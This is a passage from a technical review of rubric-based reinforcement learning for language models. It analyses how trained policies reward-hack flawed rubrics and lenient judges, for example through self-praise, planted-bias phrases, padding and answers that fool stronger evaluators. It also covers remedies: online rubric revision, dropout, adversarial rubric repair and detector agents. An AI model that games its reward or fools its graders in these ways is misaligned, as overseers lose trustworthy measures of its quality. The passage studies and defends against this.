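Here $r_t$ is the rubric reward at step $t$, $\eta_t$ is the step size, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy is from the old one. The solution multiplies the probability of each response by $\exp(\eta_t r_t)$ and rescales. This is the rule from the first section, except that the reward may now change from step to step. After $T$ steps, the factors have multiplied together:

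$$\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\,r_t(y)\right)$$

Taking the ratio for two responses A and B removes the rescaling:

$$\log\frac{\pi_T(A)}{\pi_T(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\,\bigl(r_t(A)-r_t(B)\bigr)$$

The final policy depends on the sum of all past rewards, and rewards from the latest rubric count no more than earlier ones. To undo an exploit, a revised rubric therefore has to outweigh all the reward the exploit has already earned.

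Suppose a flawed rubric scores an exploit 0.1 higher than an honest answer for 100 steps, with a step size of 0.1. The exploit gains 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0 in log-odds, which multiplies the ratio of exploits to honest answers by about 2.7. A revised rubric then scores the honest answer 0.8 higher than the exploit. Each step now lowers the exploit's log-odds by 0.08, so the policy needs about 12.5 steps to return to where it started.

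How long a repair takes depends on the size of the new gap. In the four-rollout example, the old rubric favoured A over B by 0.2. The table shows how many steps each revision would need to undo 100 steps of training on the old rubric. The last column repeats the calculation with GRPO's advantages in place of the raw rewards, assuming the make-up of the group stays the same:

| Revision | A's reward | B's reward | Steps needed, using rewards | Steps needed, using advantages |
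|---|---|---|---|---|
| New criterion, weight 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | Never | Never |
| New criterion, weight 2 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 140 | 52 |
| New criterion, weight 3 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 80 | 43 |
| New criterion, weight 1, with a veto | 0 | 0.83 | 24 | 46 |

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes most of the difference in how fast a veto and a moderate weight repair the damage. Without that division, the veto would be several times faster by the formula.

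A repair can take even longer to work when each prompt has its own rubric. Suppose a policy uses the same exploit on every prompt, and what it learns on one prompt transfers fully to the others. If the exploit raises reward by 0.1 under unrepaired rubrics and lowers it by 0.8 under repaired ones, it keeps spreading until more than one in nine prompts has a repaired rubric.

### What the derivation leaves open

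Li and colleagues use the formula to argue for revision throughout training. They split the reward into true quality and an error, $r_t = r^\star + \Delta_t$. Suppose that, among high-scoring responses, the better of two always leads by at least $\gamma_t$ in true quality, and that the errors on the two differ by at most $\varepsilon_t$. The better response B then stays more common than the worse response A as long as

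$$\log\frac{\pi_0(B)}{\pi_0(A)} + \sum_t \eta_t\gamma_t > \sum_t \eta_t\varepsilon_t$$

CARE's repairs are meant to reduce $\varepsilon_t$, and its sharper criteria are meant to widen the reward gap between responses that really differ in quality. The researchers state that the result doesn't prove that any particular way of revising a rubric will do either. A mistaken repair increases the error, and the formula then counts that error at every later step.

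They also claim that a static rubric will inevitably rank the responses in the wrong order once its accumulated error exceeds the left-hand side. This claim is too strong, because $\gamma_t$ is only a lower bound on the true difference in quality. The true difference could be much larger than $\gamma_t$, or the error could favour the better response.

The update is idealized because it adjusts every possible response exactly, whereas GRPO learns only from the few responses it samples, clips large changes, and uses one network for all prompts.

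The formula also omits the penalty that keeps many policies close to a fixed reference model. A penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the influence of every earlier reward by $1/(1+\eta\beta)$ at each step, so old rewards fade. CARE's penalty has a coefficient of 0.001. With a step size of 0.1, a reward would lose about 3% of its influence over 300 steps, so the undiscounted sum is a close approximation for runs like this one.

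### Falling rewards, improving answers

CARE's training reward dipped near steps 100 and 200 before rising again. One pass over the data takes about 94 steps, so prompts start to return with stricter rubrics from the previous pass at around those steps. Li and colleagues say this partially explains the dips. The timing is consistent with their statement that a revision takes effect the next time its prompt is visited, since revisions that applied immediately would have lowered rewards from the beginning. Scoring saved rollouts from just before and after each dip with the same rubric would test the explanation directly.

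The policy seems to have kept improving through the dips in reward. The researchers trained CARE three times with different random seeds and compared each policy's answers to 300 held-out prompts with GPT-4.1's anchors. The win rate averaged 24.0% at step 100, 35.3% at step 200 and 45.0% at step 300, and the three runs never differed by more than a point. The gain between steps 200 and 300 had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 17 points, based on resampling the prompts. Stopping training at the second dip because the reward had fallen would have missed that gain.

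In *DR Tulu*, Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not necessarily go with higher benchmark scores. They also found that some scores that looked flat at first, such as those on DeepResearchBench, improved with longer training.

RLER's pruning rule is one reason to expect a poor match between reward and policy quality. Suppose all rollouts meet a prompt's five permanent criteria, and half of them meet each of the five active ones. With equal weights, the mean reward is 0.75. If the policy learns to meet all five active criteria, the mean rises to 1, but the rule then deletes those criteria. Once the writer adds five new ones that half the rollouts meet, the mean returns to 0.75, even though the policy has improved.

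Two runs also collect different criteria, so the one with the higher reward may just have the easier rubric. But the mismatch could have other causes, because DR Tulu's total reward also includes formatting, search and citations, and a policy can raise its reward by exploiting any part of it. The finding is a good reason not to choose between models by training reward, but it doesn't show how much of the mismatch came from changing rubrics.

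### How much does a late revision cost?

Revising a rubric takes time, and training can either wait for the revision or continue with the previous rubric. AMARIS continues training and scores each step's rollouts with rubrics that are at most one version out of date. It pauses to wait for the next revision only when continuing would exceed that limit.

With a global rubric, diagnosis and revision took an average of 676 seconds per step, including 426 to diagnose individual rollouts and only 31 to rewrite the rubric. Wu and colleagues report that a 400-step run took about 146 hours when training waited for every revision, 92% longer than with a static rubric. Running the revision in the background took about 80 hours, 5% longer than with a static rubric. From these figures, a step with a static rubric takes about 684 seconds, so the background work only just fits within a step. If training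 were faster or diagnosis slower, either the pauses would become longer or the limit of one version would have to rise. Revising per-prompt rubrics increased training time by 67% with waiting and 3% in the background.

The researchers also varied how often AMARIS revised a global rubric. The table gives the benchmark scores for both tests, with the standard deviation over five evaluations of the default model:

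| Benchmark | Every step, training waits | Every step, in the background (default) | Every 2 steps | Every 4 steps | Every 6 steps | Every 8 steps | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.3 | 41.1 | 41.3 | 41.0 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 0.95 |
| HealthBench | 35.7 | 35.6 | 35.7 | 35.5 | 35.2 | 35.3 | 1.18 |
| IFEval | 81.6 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 81.4 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 0.38 |
| InfoBench | 86.4 | 86.6 | 86.7 | 86.5 | 86.2 | 86.8 | 0.26 |
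| IFBench | 36.6 | 36.4 | 36.6 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 36.3 | 0.58 |
| WritingBench | 60.0 | 60.4 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 59.1 | 59.7 | 0.97 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 41.8 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 41.6 | 41.3 | 41.7 | 1.08 |

Waiting for the newest rubric changed no score by more than 0.4 points, and the out-of-date rubric did better on two of the seven tests. These differences, and those between revising every step and every two steps, are smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations of one model. The scores are too close to support Wu and colleagues' suggestion that two steps' worth of rollouts gives the updater better evidence.

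Revising the rubrics every six steps gave the lowest score on all seven tests, which the researchers attribute to the rubrics falling behind the policy. If so, revising every eight steps should have lowered scores further, but they recovered. The researchers attribute the recovery to the updater having more evidence after a longer interval. Chance variation between training runs could also explain the pattern, since the margins of error don't account for it.

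These results suggest that a delay of a few steps does not harm overall quality. They are weaker evidence about exploits, because none of the benchmarks counts them. By the accumulated-reward formula, one more step on the flawed rubric in the worked example adds only 0.01 to the exploit's log-odds. CARE's delay of about 94 steps between visits is riskier, because an exploit can spread through other prompts in the meantime.

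### Holding one part still while the other learns

A well-known way to keep training stable when the reward changes is to update only one component at a time. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a rubric writer and a judge in turn. Both start from Qwen3-8B and learn from pairs of answers where the preferred answer is known.

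Rubric-ARM begins each round by training the judge. The rubric writer, which is frozen at this stage, produces one rubric per example. The judge reuses that rubric over several updates and earns a reward when it picks the preferred answer. A smaller part of its reward depends on addressing every criterion. Rubric-ARM then freezes the judge and trains the writer, which earns a reward of 1 whenever its rubric leads the judge to pick the preferred answer.

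The policy that answers users' prompts starts training only after the writer and judge have finished their alternating training, so its reward comes from two fixed models. Rubric-ARM therefore tests a way to build a reward, but doesn't test revising one while a policy learns from it.

The paper's theoretical analysis concerns which component should learn first. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge is right when it uses rubric $r$, and let $u_j$ and $u_r$ be the directions in parameter space that make the judge's decision and the writer's rubric more likely. The variance of the judge's gradient, with a reused rubric, is

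$$p(1-p)\,\lVert u_j\rVert^2$$

and the variance of the writer's gradient, with a fixed judge, is

$$\mathbb{E}_r\left[p(1-p)\,\lVert u_r\rVert^2\right] + \mathrm{Var}_r(p\,u_r)$$

The writer has an extra source of noise because it samples different rubrics, which push its parameters in different directions. Xu and colleagues conclude that the writer's early updates are noisier and that the judge should train first.

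The proof assumes that the writer's gradient is large enough relative to the judge's. When $p$ is the same for every rubric, this assumption is the conclusion rearranged, so the argument depends on whether the assumption holds in practice. The researchers consider it plausible because both models write texts of similar length.

The formulas also use the raw reward, whereas GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Suppose the writer chooses equally often between two rubrics, the judge is right 90% of the time with one and 60% with the other, and training can adjust only the log-odds of that choice. The noise from the judge's decisions is then 0.04 and the extra noise is 0.14. If the average reward of 0.75 is subtracted first, both rubrics change the log-odds by the same amount on average, in the same direction, and the extra noise disappears. The real gap between writer and judge is therefore probably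 smaller than the analysis suggests.

In the experiment on training order, training the writer first lowered the average score on ten tests of preference judgments from 74.8 to 72.4. About 70% of that difference comes from one test of precise instruction following, where the score fell from 41.9 to 24.4. Neither this experiment nor the theorem compares alternating updates with training both models at once, so neither shows that alternation prevents the instability that motivated it.

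A rubric that changes during training should still stay fixed while each update is calculated, which GRPO already requires within a group. The evidence so far doesn't show that it needs to stay fixed for many steps. DynamicRubric uses longer fixed phases, but in Chen and colleagues' runs these left many groups with identical rewards. AMARIS revised its rubric at every step without an obvious loss.

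### Measuring progress on a moving reward

Since the training reward can't show whether the policy is improving, developers need a measure that stays the same throughout the run. The basic version is a set of held-out prompts with fixed rubrics. At regular intervals, a judge that isn't used in training scores the policy's responses to these prompts. The judge's version and instructions must also stay fixed, or the measure will change too.

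CARE's checkpoint tests come close to this. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct supplied the training reward, and Gemini 3 Pro judged the win rates against GPT-4.1's anchors. Training and evaluation were not fully separate, because Gemini had helped screen the training anchors, and GPT-4.1 wrote both those anchors and the comparison answers. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the policy with Qwen3-8B-Thinking, which had no role in CARE's training. The policy's win rate rose from 16% before training to 30%, 52% and 69% at steps 100, 200 and 300. Its InfoBench score rose more slowly, from 74.8 to 80.9, 82.1 and 84.0.

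Developers can also separate the two causes of a change in the training reward. Let $\bar R(\pi, G)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$'s responses under rubric $G$. When both change,

$$\bar R(\pi',G') - \bar R(\pi,G) = \left[\bar R(\pi',G) - \bar R(\pi,G)\right] + \left[\bar R(\pi',G') - \bar R(\pi',G)\right]$$

The first bracket is the change in the policy's score under the old rubric, and the second is the change in score from switching to the new rubric on the same responses. To calculate them, the judge only has to do one extra round of marking, applying the old rubric to the new responses.

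Averages alone would still not show the reversal in the four-rollout example, where both brackets are zero. A small set of known exploits, each paired with an honest answer to the same prompt, would reveal it. After every revision, the judge can rescore the pairs to check whether each honest answer now scores higher than its paired exploit.

A fixed rubric can have gaps of its own, and a policy trained on similar criteria may learn to exploit those same gaps. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, frontier models preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric and the untrained policy when they didn't. Some regular checks should therefore compare whole answers without a rubric.

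## Judge errors and the alternatives to online revision

Online revision changes the rubric but not the judge that applies it, so it can remove only the reward hacking that better-worded criteria can prevent. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much hacking comes from the judge and how much from the rubric. Other researchers have tried remedies that don't revise the rubric during training, and some of these use fewer resources.

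### Separating the judge's errors from the rubric's

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, on medical or science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 formed a panel that assessed the policies but took no part in training. Beforehand, the researchers compared several candidate judges with the panel's majority vote on the untrained model's answers:

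| Judge | Wrongly credits, medicine | Wrongly credits, science | Wrongly refuses, medicine | Wrongly refuses, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

All three judges err mostly by giving credit too easily, which is the kind of error a policy can exploit.

To follow this during training, the researchers checked the policy every 25 steps and picked out the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these that the whole panel rejects, counted by weight:

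$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the judge credits it now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

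A rising exploitation rate doesn't by itself show that a policy is getting worse, because the rate can also rise when the policy runs out of real improvements and errors make up a larger share of the new credit. But the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini also got worse on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 was the grader. Its score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200 and then fell to 27.7 by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9 and ended at 31.6. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in the exploitation rate under GPT-4o-mini, so a larger policy doesn't avoid the problem.

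The panel makes mistakes too. On answers that medical and science experts had marked, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, but GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80, within the panel's range. Some of the credit that the panel rejected in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may therefore have been deserved.

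To measure the rubric's contribution, the researchers asked for ratings of whole answers from 1 to 7, without a rubric. Training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge lowered the rating by 2.26 in medicine and 1.65 in science. Training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge lowered it by 0.95 in medicine and 0.31 in science. Changing the judge reduced the decline by 58% in medicine and 81% in science.

The decline that remained with the stronger judge is a rough estimate of what better criteria could have recovered. It is rough because each figure comes from one training run and the stronger judge still made mistakes. The stronger judge removed more than half of the decline in both subjects, but in medicine the panel still mostly preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained policy's.

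### What a new criterion can and cannot fix

Revision can help most when a rubric is missing criteria. During the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of content requirements to 42.5%, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on requirements about correctness and avoiding faults. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The rubric did not penalize padding or false claims, and a criterion against them would have.

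Results on HealthBench indirectly support this. Its physician-written rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on correctness and avoiding faults, compared with 8.6% in the training rubrics. On HealthBench prompts, panel verdicts with and without the rubric agreed in 58.5% of the comparisons that had a clear winner, compared with 27.8% on prompts like those used in training. The prompts differ too, so the balance of the rubrics may not be the only reason for the higher agreement. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding negative criteria and revising rubrics online as next steps, but they tested neither.

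Judge errors are harder to fix by editing the rubric. The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. The judge gave credit for meeting only part of a compound requirement in 36.0% of cases, for something the answer only implied or left unsupported in 34.6%, and for a related idea or merely the right topic in 29.4%. Splitting compound criteria might prevent up to about a third of these errors. However, the grading instructions already required the judge to refuse credit if any part was missing, so clearer text doesn't guarantee correct marking.

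GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but both made almost the same mix of mistakes. A rubric writer could therefore use one judge's mistakes to decide how to word criteria for another.

A short calculation shows when a new penalty works despite an unreliable judge. Suppose an exploit earns $g$ extra marks and the rubric writer adds a criterion of weight $w$ for avoiding it. If the judge detects the exploit with probability $d$ and wrongly reports it in an honest answer with probability $f$, the honest answer has the higher expected score only if

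$$w(d-f) > g$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.02$, a weight of $1.14g$ is enough. With $d = 0.3$, the weight must exceed $3.6g$, and every false alarm then subtracts that much from an honest answer's reward. If the judge reports the exploit no more often in answers that use it than in honest ones, no weight will work.

### Planting a bias in the judge

CHERRL, the test environment from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric‑Based Reinforcement Learning*, makes a judge's error observable by adding it on purpose. The training reward is

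$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer. Both judges are Qwen3.5-27B, the policy is Qwen3-4B, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main runs. The clean judge may still have biases of its own.

They date the onset of hacking to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature both pass a threshold. Because the choice of thresholds is arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and took the most common result. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs:

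| Planted bias | What earns the bonus | Onset, instruction following | Onset, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Phrases of blessing | Never | Step 68 |
| Lexical | Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Format | A particular layout | Step 301 | Never |
| Self-praise | Praise of its own answer | Step 478 | Step 460 |

The researchers explain the timing by how often each feature occurred in good answers during the first 60 steps. In the self-praise runs, the odds that a good answer praised itself were a little over half those of a poor answer, so rewarding good answers slowed the spread of self-praise. The lexical and tone features occurred about as often in good answers as in poor ones and spread much sooner. Raising or lowering $\alpha$ changed when the features spread but not the order in which they did.

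A judge can therefore seem safe for hundreds of steps before the policy starts exploiting it. CARE's main runs lasted only 300 steps. The step at which exploitation starts depends on the policy, the data and the size of the bonus, so step counts don't transfer directly between setups. Still, a short run is weak evidence that a revised rubric has no exploits left.

Some common benchmarks also didn't show the damage. It was clear on HealthBench, where the policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4 and the one that learned self-praise scored 36.1, below the starting model's 42.8. But among the policies trained on instruction following, the self-praising one scored higher on Arena-Hard (10.5) than the one without a planted bias (8.5). The researchers suggest that Arena-Hard's judge shares some of the preferences the policy learned to exploit. Gains on Arena-Hard, which make up much of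 the evidence for OnlineRubrics and CARE, therefore don't show that a policy has stopped hacking.

### Could a revision system detect the planted bias?

CHERRL also introduces a detector, a language-model agent that reads the training log. It receives the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but no information about the planted bias. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, counts how often the suspected feature appears, and narrows down when that feature began to spread.

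The agent found the hacking in all six runs. With Qwen3.5-plus as its model, its estimates of the onset were off by 120 steps in total, 82 of which came from the slow-growing format bias. Claude Code, a general programming agent, also found every case but was off by 198 to 420 steps, depending on the model it used. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so these figures don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

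This favours revision methods that give the rubric writer material from before the current batch. OnlineRubrics does this when the starting model is the control, CARE does it with anchors, and AMARIS does it with records. RLER's rubric writer reads only the latest rollouts, much as the monitors that missed half the cases did.

Detecting the exploit alone wouldn't be enough to close it. Suppose the clean score is the share of ten criteria, each of weight 1, that an answer meets, and the rubric writer adds a criterion of weight $w$ against self-praise. A self-praising answer gains the bonus of 0.5 and loses $w/(10+w)$, so the penalty outweighs the bonus only if $w$ is above 10, more than the combined weight of the original criteria. If a veto cancelled the rubric score but not the bonus, a self-praising answer would still score 0.5 and beat any honest answer that scored lower.

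A real judge's bias would affect its marks on the criteria rather than add a separate bonus. Such a bias could be easier to outweigh, but the judge might also overlook the behaviour it favours when marking a new criterion about it. If the same model writes the rubric, as in CARE, it may not recognize the behaviour as a fault. CHERRL leaves repairs to future work, so its experiments don't show whether any revised rubric would stop a planted bias.

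### Scoring on a random subset of the criteria

In Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues ignore a random share $f$ of the criteria at each step. They score all rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise GRPO would compare scores based on different criteria. The judge already marks every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra calls.

To see what this does, let $\delta_k$ be the difference between a rollout's mark on criterion $k$ and the group's average mark. The rollout's lead over the group, before division by the standard deviation, is the sum of $w_k\delta_k$ over the criteria kept. If each criterion is kept with probability $1-f$, the lead has

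$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

On average, dropout shrinks every rollout's lead by the same factor, but it adds the most noise when the lead depends on one criterion. With $f = 0.5$ and weights of 1, a lead of 1 from a single criterion has a variance of 0.25, while the same lead spread evenly over five criteria has a variance of 0.05. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gives a less reliable reward than a broad improvement.

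Dropout doesn't protect against a trick that gets credit on every criterion. In the four-rollout example, the judge credits the announcement on all five criteria, so it gets full marks on any subset and no other rollout can score higher. Dropout also can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions.

The table gives scores from the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on HealthBench-Hard (medicine) and ResearchQA (science), after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600:

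| Policy and subject | Best score, no dropout | Late score, no dropout | Late score, 30% dropout | Late score, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
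| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the late score in 11 of the 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. It slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. For the same policy in medicine, the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected fell only from 40.4% to 37.2%. Each condition had one run, and the better dropout rate varied with the model and subject.

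Many rubrics contain redundant criteria, which weakens the effect of randomly dropping criteria. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each independently with probability 0.5 removes the requirement on only one step in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which removes it on half the steps. This further improved the stronger judge's scores for every model size and both subjects.

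They compared dropout with POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the rollouts' marks vary most. In medicine, POW3R's late score was 27.0, below the 28.2 with no intervention. They suggest that the criteria with the most varied marks may be the ones the policy is currently learning to exploit. RLER uses a similar measure to decide which added criteria to keep, so it may have the same problem. However, the POW3R result comes from one run, and RLER does not change the weights of the permanent criteria.

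### Repairing the rubric before training

Haocheng Yang, Yuchao Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for exploits before the policy has a chance to. Their method, RubricArmor, starts from a rubric that a language model wrote from the prompt, then repeats these steps:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should pass every criterion but seriously fail the task, and it names the defect.
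2. The judge marks the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which isn't given the criteria, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair agent revises the rubric, using a record of earlier attacks and repairs.
5. The revision stands only if the answer now loses marks and a review agent confirms that the other valid requirements are intact.

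In one example, the original rubric requires only that an answer name Paris as the capital of France. The attacker's answer does so but places Paris in Asia, and the revised rubric checks for that error. The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops after three in a row without an accepted revision.

Across nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, the original rubrics ranked that answer higher 70.1% of the time on average, and RubricArmor's did so 77.1% of the time. When the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, the figure was 71.7%, and on two of the nine sets the revised rubrics did worse than the originals. Online methods could adopt RubricArmor's safeguard of checking that each edit lowers the score of the exploit that prompted it.

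RubricArmor can also make a weak judge more accurate. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 63.4% with the original rubrics to 71.5% with the repaired ones. The researchers attribute the gain to criteria that state the facts needed to apply them, so the judge needs less knowledge of its own. Revision can therefore reduce some judge errors, provided the added facts are correct.

*Chasing the Tail* also improves rubrics before training, but it compares good answers with better ones instead of searching for bad answers that pass. *Rubric Armor* compared the two methods using the same rubric writer and judge. Rubrics from *Chasing the Tail* ranked the better answer higher in 74.0% of pairs, 3.1 points below RubricArmor.

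They also trained three policies on 2,000 prompts with each kind of rubric. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GPT-4.1 as the grader:

| Rubric used in training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.9 | 53.5 | 28.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 30.2 | 54.1 | 29.6 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 31.9 | 55.0 | 30.0 |
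| RubricArmor | 33.6 | 56.6 | 32.2 |

RubricArmor also did best on these three measures for the other two policies, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. However, each run lasted only about 47 training steps (three passes over 2,000 prompts in batches of 128). In the other experiments, hacking became visible at step 68 at the earliest and often only after step 200. The policies learned more from RubricArmor's rubrics in a short time, but the runs were probably too short to test whether those rubrics resist hacking.

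RubricArmor also depends on which exploits its attacker proposes. A policy tries many thousands of answers and may find an exploit that the attacker missed. But RubricArmor can close a loophole before the policy has ever used it, while online revision can only close one after the exploit appears.

### A stronger judge, or an earlier stop

A stronger judge addresses the errors that rubric revision is least able to fix, and Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that it works. Their better runs used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, as the judge, so the improvement didn't require a frontier model. A stronger judge can be expensive because it grades every rollout. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini per input token and 25 times as much per output token, which is why Yang and colleagues used it only for periodic tests.

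A judge's strength is also hard to establish in advance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grading errors, reports that 18 judges scored between 56% and 85% on difficult rubric items, where guessing would score 50%. It also describes an experiment in which policies exploited judges that didn't reason before marking, whatever the judges' size. When the training judge did reason, the policy learned answers that also fooled the stronger evaluating judge, and it won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. A better training judge can therefore make the remaining exploits harder for outside evaluators to detect.

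Developers could instead combine several judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) holds the rubric fixed and uses a group of judges to supply the training reward. This should help most with errors that the judges don't share, but GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B make a similar mix of mistakes, which suggests that judges share many errors.

The easiest remedy may be to stop training early enough. In every row of the dropout table, the best score without dropout is higher than either late score with dropout. A developer could test each checkpoint with a stronger judge and keep the best one without changing the reward, although picking the highest of many noisy scores slightly overstates how good that checkpoint is.

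Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to choose the stopping point without a stronger judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sample answers, and calculate how likely the policy is to write the same answers without the rubric. The smaller the difference in log-probability, the more the policy has learned to follow the rubric unprompted. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, this measure stopped improving partway through training while the training reward kept rising, and its peak was within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score in every run. But it measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't detect a fault that the rubric leaves out.

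### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Extra cost | Need for a frontier model | Can it catch an unforeseen exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online revision | Missing or badly worded criteria | Comparisons throughout training, such as 41% more time per step for CARE | Not essential, though CARE used GPT-4.1 for its anchors | Yes, if the rubric writer notices it and the judge can apply the new criterion |
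| Rubric Dropout | Tricks that depend on a few criteria | Almost none | None | It weakens some without identifying them |
| RubricArmor | Missing or vague criteria | Several rounds of model calls per prompt, once | Not essential: the default writer was Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Only if the attacker thinks of it |
| *Chasing the Tail* | Criteria too coarse to separate good answers | Comparisons before training | Strong models' answers gave the best results | Only if it appears in the answers compared |
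| Stronger judge | Wrongly credited criteria | A higher price for every mark | Not essential, but the judge must be accurate | Only if it breaks an existing criterion |

Online revision is the only one of these remedies that can add a penalty for behaviour nobody anticipated. Its drawbacks are easiest to justify in long training runs, where the policy has time to find such behaviour, and when the judge is already reliable.

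The direct comparisons cover only a few of these choices. RubricArmor beat *Chasing the Tail* in short runs, dropout beat POW3R, and GPT-OSS-120B beat GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Li and colleagues compared CARE with OnlineRubrics and with a static rubric that included general precautions. But none of these groups compared online revision with dropout, RubricArmor or a stronger judge by training the same policy with each, so we can't tell from their results which remedy gives the most improvement for its cost.

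Combinations of these methods are also untested, although *Rubric Armor* describes its method as complementary to dynamic rubrics and dropout. Starting with a repaired rubric and revising it online seems straightforward, and a stronger judge should make any new criterion more effective.

Dropout needs more care, because it could remove a criterion that was added to close an exploit. In the four-rollout example, a new criterion of weight 2 changes the announcement's advantage from +1.51 to −0.58. If dropout removed that criterion on half the steps and left the others in place, the announcement's average advantage would be +0.47, and training would keep reinforcing the announcement. Even at weight 3, the average would be slightly positive. A developer who combined dropout with online revision would have to exempt the criteria that guard against known exploits.

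## Whether revision converges or keeps chasing new exploits

Online revision can penalize an exploit that nobody foresaw, but only after the policy has started to use it. If each revision leaves fewer exploits to find, the rubric will eventually need few further changes. But if the policy keeps finding new ones, revision has to continue throughout training, and the policy will usually be earning reward from some exploit that the rubric doesn't yet penalize.

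### Four meanings of convergence

"Converges" could mean that the rubric stops changing, that the policy stops changing, that new exploits become rarer, or that true quality keeps rising. A training run can achieve one of these without the others.

The rubric can stop changing because the rubric writer no longer detects a fault. Suppose every rollout for a prompt opens with the announcement from the four-rollout example and earns full marks. RLER's writer adds no criterion about announcements, because they don't distinguish the rollouts, and the tied rewards give no training signal, so the rubric and the policy both stop changing while the answer is still bad.

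Answer quality can also keep rising even if the rubric never reaches a final version. For example, once the policy learns to cite a relevant study, the rubric's writer may require the study's main result, and later its limitations. If the policy meets each requirement without exploiting it, its answers improve with every revision.

A fall in new exploits does not necessarily mean that revision has converged. Long training can narrow the range of answers a policy writes, so a policy that relies on one undetected exploit may produce few others.

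The rubric in AMARIS was still changing late in training, although the mix of updates could make it look settled. In the last 80 of 400 steps, three quarters of the updates were maintenance, which is supposed to keep the rubric largely as it is. But by Wu and colleagues' counts, maintenance updates still made about 2.5 edits each, compared with 2.9 for defensive updates and 3.3 for curriculum updates. If those averages held throughout training, edits per update fell only from about 2.9 in the first 80 steps to 2.7 in the last 80, though the later edits may have been smaller.

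### The case for convergence

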